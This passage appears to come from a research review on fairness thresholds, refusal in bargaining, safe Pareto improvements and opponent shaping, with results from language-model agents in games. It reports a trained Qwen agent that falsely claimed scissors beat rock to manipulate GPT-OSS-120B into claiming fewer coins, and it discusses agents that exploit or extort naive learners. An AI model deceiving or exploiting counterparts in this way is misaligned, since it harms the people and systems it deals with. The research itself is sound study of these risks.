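Garrabrant's examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If each player objects only when the other gets more, the fair sets overlap wherever both cooperate equally often. The best of these outcomes is full cooperation, which gives each player 1.

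In a second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. It will accept less than 1.1 if the other player loses a further 0.1 for every point it gives up:

other's payoff ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − own payoff)

When both players apply this rule, the best outcome they both accept has each player cooperating about 77% of the time and getting 23/30, or about 0.77. This is almost a quarter less than they would get from full cooperation, but they would get nothing if both rejected everything below 1.1.

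The theorem shows that a mutually acceptable outcome exists, but a player may still dislike it. Suppose the second player's fair set contains only outcomes in which it defects, which the condition allows. The rule above still lets the first player cooperate up to 33% of the time. At 33%, the first player gets −0.33 and the defector gets 0.66. Since every level of cooperation in that range is Pareto optimal within the overlap, the procedure may choose any of them. A player that wants to protect its security value has to build that protection into its fair set.

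In the introduction to the series, Garrabrant presents this approach as attractive because each player can individually specify what division it would accept as fair, without the players first agreeing on a standard.

### When refusal does not change the offer

Partial refusal deters unfair offers only if the proposer knows about it before committing to a demand. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that a refuser expects the other side to adapt to its policy but will not adapt in return. The other side can reason in the same way and commit to a high demand before it learns the refuser's policy. Random refusal then causes less damage than a firm threshold, but it does not prevent the demand.

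Other people may also have trouble checking that a refusal was random. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes its author's own performance review. The author told a manager in advance how likely they were to stay in the job after each possible rating, from 100% for the best to 50% for the worst. The author got an average rating, which meant a 90% chance of staying, then rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager did not see the roll, so an employee who had never intended to leave could have told the same story.

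Repeated offers give a proposer another way to exploit partial refusal. It can start by proposing to keep 9 out of 10, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer an equal split if the responder refuses. A commenter on Samin's post calculated that the proposer then gets about 7 on average and the responder about 3. Samin would reject every opening offer from such a proposer, explain the policy, and apply random refusal only to the final offer. But a proposer may have a good reason to return with a better offer, such as discovering that its alternative was worse than it thought. A responder who never reconsiders would lose those deals.

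Additional players can make even the formal procedure fail. In *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, Garrabrant adds a third player who has no actions and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. Anything that helps those two hurts the third, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, and the procedure may pick mutual defection even though both active players would prefer to cooperate.

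Garrabrant's remedy has each player list the players whose actions affect its payoff or its fair set. The procedure settles the first two players' actions before it considers the third player, a spectator, so the first two cooperate. A commenter pointed out that this fails if the third player can give one of the others a tiny bonus, because then every player depends on every other. Garrabrant agreed and had no solution.

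One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that when two agents disagree, each should get what the other thinks is fair, and a third agent should take whatever is left. In the example with (12, 12) and (11, 13), the third agent would get the one remaining point. The idea fails if the two agents can bribe the third to share that point, or if everyone has to be part of the deal.

### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

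Partial refusal is meant to deter false claims by making disagreement more harmful. A safe Pareto improvement instead makes disagreement less harmful while trying to leave each side's demands unchanged. It changes how agents bargain so that each is at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. They would have to agree on those odds, but not on who deserves the territory.

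Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in Chicken. Here, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. An agreement to toss a coin for who swerves is worth 3 to each on average, so two drivers who each expect the other to swerve, and therefore expect to get 5, will both turn it down.

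The second driver has a third option, to concede, which gives it 0 and the first driver 8. It would never choose this, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But the drivers can use it in a binding agreement. They write down their moves instead of making them, and the agreement specifies the real actions and payments for each pair of written moves.

| Written moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
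|---|---|---|
| Both straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first driver writes "straight", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to the second, which changes the payoffs from (8, 0) to (5, 3). If both write "straight", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise.

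Each new payoff is half the old one, plus 2.5, so each driver still ranks its options, including gambles, in the same order. In both games, a driver should go straight only if it thinks the chance that the other will swerve is above 5/6. Both drivers therefore have reason to play as they would have in the old game, and neither can end up worse off, even if they disagree about who would have backed down.

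The option to concede is essential here. Without it, the drivers can get at most 6 in total, which they already get when only one swerves. The agreement would have to leave the payoffs of 5 and 1 unchanged, and a formula of this kind that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so the crash would stay at −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in almost any game whose total payoff varies, the players can get around this limit by selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the moves they write down.

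Renegotiation, the method of DiGiovanni and colleagues described earlier, changes only the inefficient outcomes, so it can help in ordinary Chicken, but it can also change the drivers' incentives. Suppose they agree to replace every crash with 1 each, the least that either could get from an efficient outcome. If the other driver swerves, going straight gives 5 and swerving gives 3. If the other goes straight, both choices now give 1. So both go straight and get 1, which is far better than a crash, but two drivers who would otherwise both have swerved get 1 instead of 3. The agreement is safe only if it does not lead them to demand more.

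This is a central problem in DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published in April 2026. The agenda sets out two conditions that an agent might have to meet before others will join such an agreement:

- Participation independence means that the agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had not taken part.
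- Foreknowledge independence means that it demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

A driver who commits to going straight because it expects the agreement to prevent a crash can meet the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni leaves open whether agents need to meet both. Either condition would be hard to verify, because an agent would have to prove what it would have done in circumstances that never arose.

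Another approach in the agenda is a surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor a new goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that anyone making threats will target the new goal. If a threat is carried out, the original goal does not suffer. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. DiGiovanni warns that developers could rule it out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system ever to change its values without human approval.

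Renegotiation also borrows from Yudkowsky. An agent offers only fallback outcomes that leave the other side no better off than if it had given in completely, so the other side should gain nothing by causing a conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend their guarantee to any number of players, but the agenda identifies a flaw in their algorithm. It makes its fallback offer even to programs that respond by renegotiating more aggressively, so those programs have little to lose by doing so. Withholding the offer from such programs appears to solve the problem, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed this formally.

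## Exploitation and refusal among language-model agents

Large language models can act as agents that bargain and play repeated games. Unlike a Q-learner that starts with an empty table, a language model starts with habits learned from human writing, which may include refusing certain offers. Further training can remove those habits, or teach another agent to exploit them.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

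In opponent shaping, an agent tries to influence what its opponent learns. Foerster and colleagues began this line of work in 2018 with LOLA. LOLA did badly in cross-play in the Bach or Stravinsky game.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' strategies and V₁ for the first agent's payoff. A naive learner treats the other agent's strategy as fixed and moves its own a small step in whatever direction raises its payoff. LOLA takes that step into account. It adjusts θ₁ to raise

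V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change a naive opponent would make next, which depends on θ₁. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that returns cooperation gives its opponent a reason to cooperate more, and this raises V₁. Reciprocity therefore pays even before the opponent has changed. Two LOLA agents can learn to play tit-for-tat in this way, according to Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*.

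LOLA requires a model of how its opponent learns, and it anticipates only the opponent's next update. M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, treats a series of games as one long game. The opponent updates its strategy between games, and the M-FOS agent is trained to maximise its total reward over the series. It can accept early losses if they lead the opponent to learn a strategy that increases the agent's later reward.

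Shaping can produce exploitation or cooperation, depending on the opponent. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work which found that the best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, but that two agents trying to extort each other both become more cooperative. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners get a payoff of only 1 each because their strategies are fixed. Shapers keep learning, so each can respond to the other's pressure to cooperate.

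Weis and colleagues trained small sequence models to play the prisoner's dilemma, choosing each move based on the whole game so far. The agents played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to identify an opponent during the game and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable, since a new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it. But when two of these extorting agents trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. If the agents knew who they were facing, or never met the random strategies, they ended up defecting.

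None of these agents has a rule about which outcomes to refuse. Both are under pressure to cooperate only while both keep learning, and the agent whose learning was frozen had no protection from exploitation.

Many shaping methods also need information about the opponent while they learn, such as its payoffs or strategy. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to find an update rule that needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the highest average score in tournaments covering five games and the highest score against copies of itself. However, its cooperation with copies is partly built in, because Lee and colleagues rewarded it for the average of both agents' payoffs when it trained against itself.

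### A language model as the victim

Garcia Segura and colleagues tried shaping on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. Two copies played each other, answering with a single letter each round. The naive copy saw only the previous round and updated after each 20-round game to raise its own payoff. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games, so its training rewarded moves that changed the opponent's later behaviour. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

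| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cooperated much less, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally cut it almost to zero. The opponent ended up with a payoff of 0.10, although mutual defection gives each player 1. Even Press and Dyson's extortioners leave their victims with at least that much.

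A threshold at the security value would have prevented this without a standard of fairness. The naive model could have guaranteed itself 1 by defecting, so it only needed a rule to defect whenever its average payoff stayed below 1. Such a low threshold makes no difference to a follower that has learned a best response, but the naive model had not learned one, probably because it learns only from moves it tries, and a model that almost always cooperates rarely observes the payoff from defecting.

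The same threshold would not have helped in Chicken, where the opponent got about its security value and the shaper got nearly three times as much. Only a fairness threshold would have given the opponent a reason to refuse. Play between two naive learners was also unfair within each run, despite their payoffs of 2.00, because one driver always swerved for the other, and chance decided which.

Shaping helped both sides in the stag hunt, where about 90% of the naive pairs had settled on the worse equilibrium. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma for the sum of both payoffs. This shifted the equilibrium so that the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. McAvoy and colleagues found that a learner pursuing only the total payoff usually ended up in the same position.

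The results held for opponents that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. But all the results come from one small model, and the agents could not talk to each other.

### Training agents to reciprocate

Exploitation does not require a shaper. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes each agent a naive learner. They used three games: the prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels; a game about dividing hats, books and balls; and Trust-and-Split, a new game with messages.

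In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the agents share the coins in proportion to their claims.

If both agents are honest and the winner takes all ten coins, each averages 50 a round, because each wins half the time. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5. An agent's security value is 27.5, because it can guarantee itself that average by claiming everything.

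Ordinary training led to the greedy outcome in every game and model family. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but then claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues compared this with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An action's advantage is the amount by which its result exceeds what the agent normally gets in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ in round t with

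A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The bracket measures how well the agent has done recently.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 while raising the other agent's by 3. Suppose also that earlier rounds were ordinary. If the last round went 2 better than usual, the formula gives −1 + 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 3.86, so training makes cooperation more likely. If it went 2 worse, the result is −5.86 and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent therefore learns to help after good rounds and withhold help after bad ones.

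Training requires the other agent's advantages, but the trained agent needs only its own observations to play. The next table gives average payoffs for agents based on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents come from ordinary training and the cooperators from training on the sum of both payoffs. In the item game, the greedy agents and cooperators are simple fixed programs, and the payoff for two cooperators follows from the rules.

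| Pair | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

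Unconditional cooperators fall below their security value against greedy agents, as the naive model did against a shaper. The Advantage Alignment agents stay close to their security value against greedy agents, and they get much of the available gain when paired with copies of themselves. Like LAFF, they take more than an equal share from partners that never retaliate.

Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit a frozen opponent in Trust-and-Split. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running at low reasoning effort, the Qwen agent's payoff rose steadily while its opponent's fell. The Qwen agent sometimes asserted that scissors beat rock and that its opponent should therefore claim less, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. A threshold on average payoffs would be a useful defence because it does not depend on how convincing the opponent's messages are. When the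 frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because no other strategy gave it a higher payoff.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down. The formula also contains no fair share. It compares a round with what the agent normally earns, so it is more like an aspiration than a fixed threshold. An agent used to bad deals could respond to a slightly better one with gratitude. These games are symmetric on average, so they do not show whether that happens.

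### Thresholds without special training

Models not trained for a particular game may still refuse low offers. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in the ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. Each model responded to a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50. In the standard version, a responder that refused got nothing. In a second version, it received 40 points for refusing, so a responder maximizing its own payoff should refuse any lower offer.

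Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason at length before answering, had the right threshold. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. The table shows how four other models responded, where the threshold is the highest offer a model refused.

| Model | Threshold when refusing pays 0 | Threshold when refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
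| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | None |

Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in all 540 games, including offers of 10 when refusing would have given it 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused almost every offer in the standard version, where any offer was better than nothing. An average rejection rate across models would hide these differences.

R1-Distill succeeded by taking the higher of two payoffs, which is not evidence of a fairness threshold. Such evidence requires an agent to refuse when refusing lowers its payoff, as it does in the standard version. Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-14B meet this requirement, but a threshold that falls from 33 to 10 when refusing becomes more attractive is hard to explain as any kind of preference.

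### Preferences and remembered norms

A model may refuse low offers because its training data describes people doing so. Bin Tareaf sees Qwen3-32B as the clearest case of a memorised boundary. Its threshold of 30 is close to the one often reported for people, a third of the total, and it gave up 7 points when it accepted 33 and 3 points when it accepted 37.

But a preference against being ahead could produce the same choices. Suppose the proposer gets nothing after a refusal, as in the standard game. Refusing an offer of 33 then gives the responder 7 more points and the proposer 67 fewer. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder that does not mind being behind (a = 0) but dislikes being ahead (b = 0.2) values a refusal at 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32. It would refuse 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did, and it would accept every offer in the standard game.

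Changing the payment for refusal would distinguish the two explanations. If this responder received 20 for refusing, its threshold would fall to 16, whereas a memorised boundary would stay near 30.

Bin Tareaf's results for the repeated prisoner's dilemma contain a better example of the effect of memory. In a version where cooperating always earned a higher payoff, Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, but in this version the model had nothing to gain by defecting in the last round.

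Estimates of inequality aversion can be equally hard to interpret. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game with totals from 2 to 10. They estimated its aversion to being behind at 0.454 and its aversion to being ahead at 0.542. For people, they cite ranges of 0.6 to 1.0 and 0.2 to 0.3, so the model reverses the human pattern of stronger aversion to being behind.

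The second estimate fits the model's generosity as a proposer, since anyone with b above one half prefers an equal split. The first estimate is doubtful because, by the earlier formula, a = 0.454 implies a threshold of about 24%, yet Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. Whole-number offers may explain the mismatch. When the total is 4, the smallest positive offer is 25%, so accepting it reveals little about a.

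Details that should not affect a stable preference can also change how models play. In Bin Tareaf's tests, reversing the order of the two actions in the instructions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) found that models cooperated differently when the game was translated into Vietnamese or when all the payoffs were multiplied by 0.1 or 10, which leaves the strategic problem unchanged.

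Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced sadness or disgust in a small Qwen3 model, either through the prompt or by altering its internal activity. The model then refused unfair offers more often, as people do in similar experiments. An opponent that can influence such a model's prompt may be able to change its fairness threshold.

Bin Tareaf's models all ran on a single consumer graphics card, and he warns that the results do not show how frontier models behave.

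### Extortionate and generous partners

Repeated games also test whether a model refuses unfair treatment. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) paired five open models with the four programs, two extortionate and two generous, that Hilbe and colleagues had used with students. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program and knew how long each game would last.

The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more the model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones, and how much less it cooperated after a program had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

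| Model | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 53 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B (instruction-tuned) | 7 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | −12 | −28 |

The instruction-tuned models, which answer without long reasoning, hardly retaliated, and Llama even cooperated more after being exploited. Two of the three reasoning models retaliated. For comparison, the gap between generous and extortionate programs was about 34 points among Hilbe and colleagues' students.

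Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games, where he had switched off its reasoning mode. How often it refuses may therefore depend on whether it reasons before answering, but the two games are too different to settle this.

Retaliation does not have to come from a concern for fairness. In some of its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B estimated the chance p that the other player would cooperate, calculated that defecting would earn 4p + 1 and cooperating 3p, and defected. That calculation leaves out later rounds and favors defecting against everyone, including generous partners.

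Jung and colleagues therefore added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The gap for Qwen3-8B grew from 53 to 80 points. The model kept cooperating with the generous programs, while its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed. The reminder did not help Llama.

Qwen3-8B gave up some of its own payoff and reduced the extortioner's by much more, as a fairness threshold would require. A model that maximized only its own total payoff would have learned to cooperate with the extortioners as well. As with the students, though, copying the other player's last move would produce similar behavior.

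### How people judge refusals involving machines

In an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues (2025), cited by Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, people raised their minimum acceptable offer when a language model was the proposer.

To test whether social norms explain this, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible split of 10 units. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of. Overall, they rated refusing a model's offer as more appropriate than refusing the same offer from a person.

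The difference was statistically significant only for offers of 6 or more, which give the responder more than half. For low offers, where a fairness threshold matters, there was no clear difference. The shift in norms therefore does not explain why people demanded more from models in the earlier experiment.

In a related experiment with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom, the recipient could not refuse. Participants still considered an equal split the most appropriate, whoever made the decision. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits as less appropriate when a model chose them on someone's behalf.

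Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant difference between how people judged a model that refused a human's offer on its user's behalf and how they judged a person who refused the same offer. They had also expected people to object to the model's refusal. Someone who gives an agent a fairness threshold may therefore face no more disapproval for its refusals than for their own.
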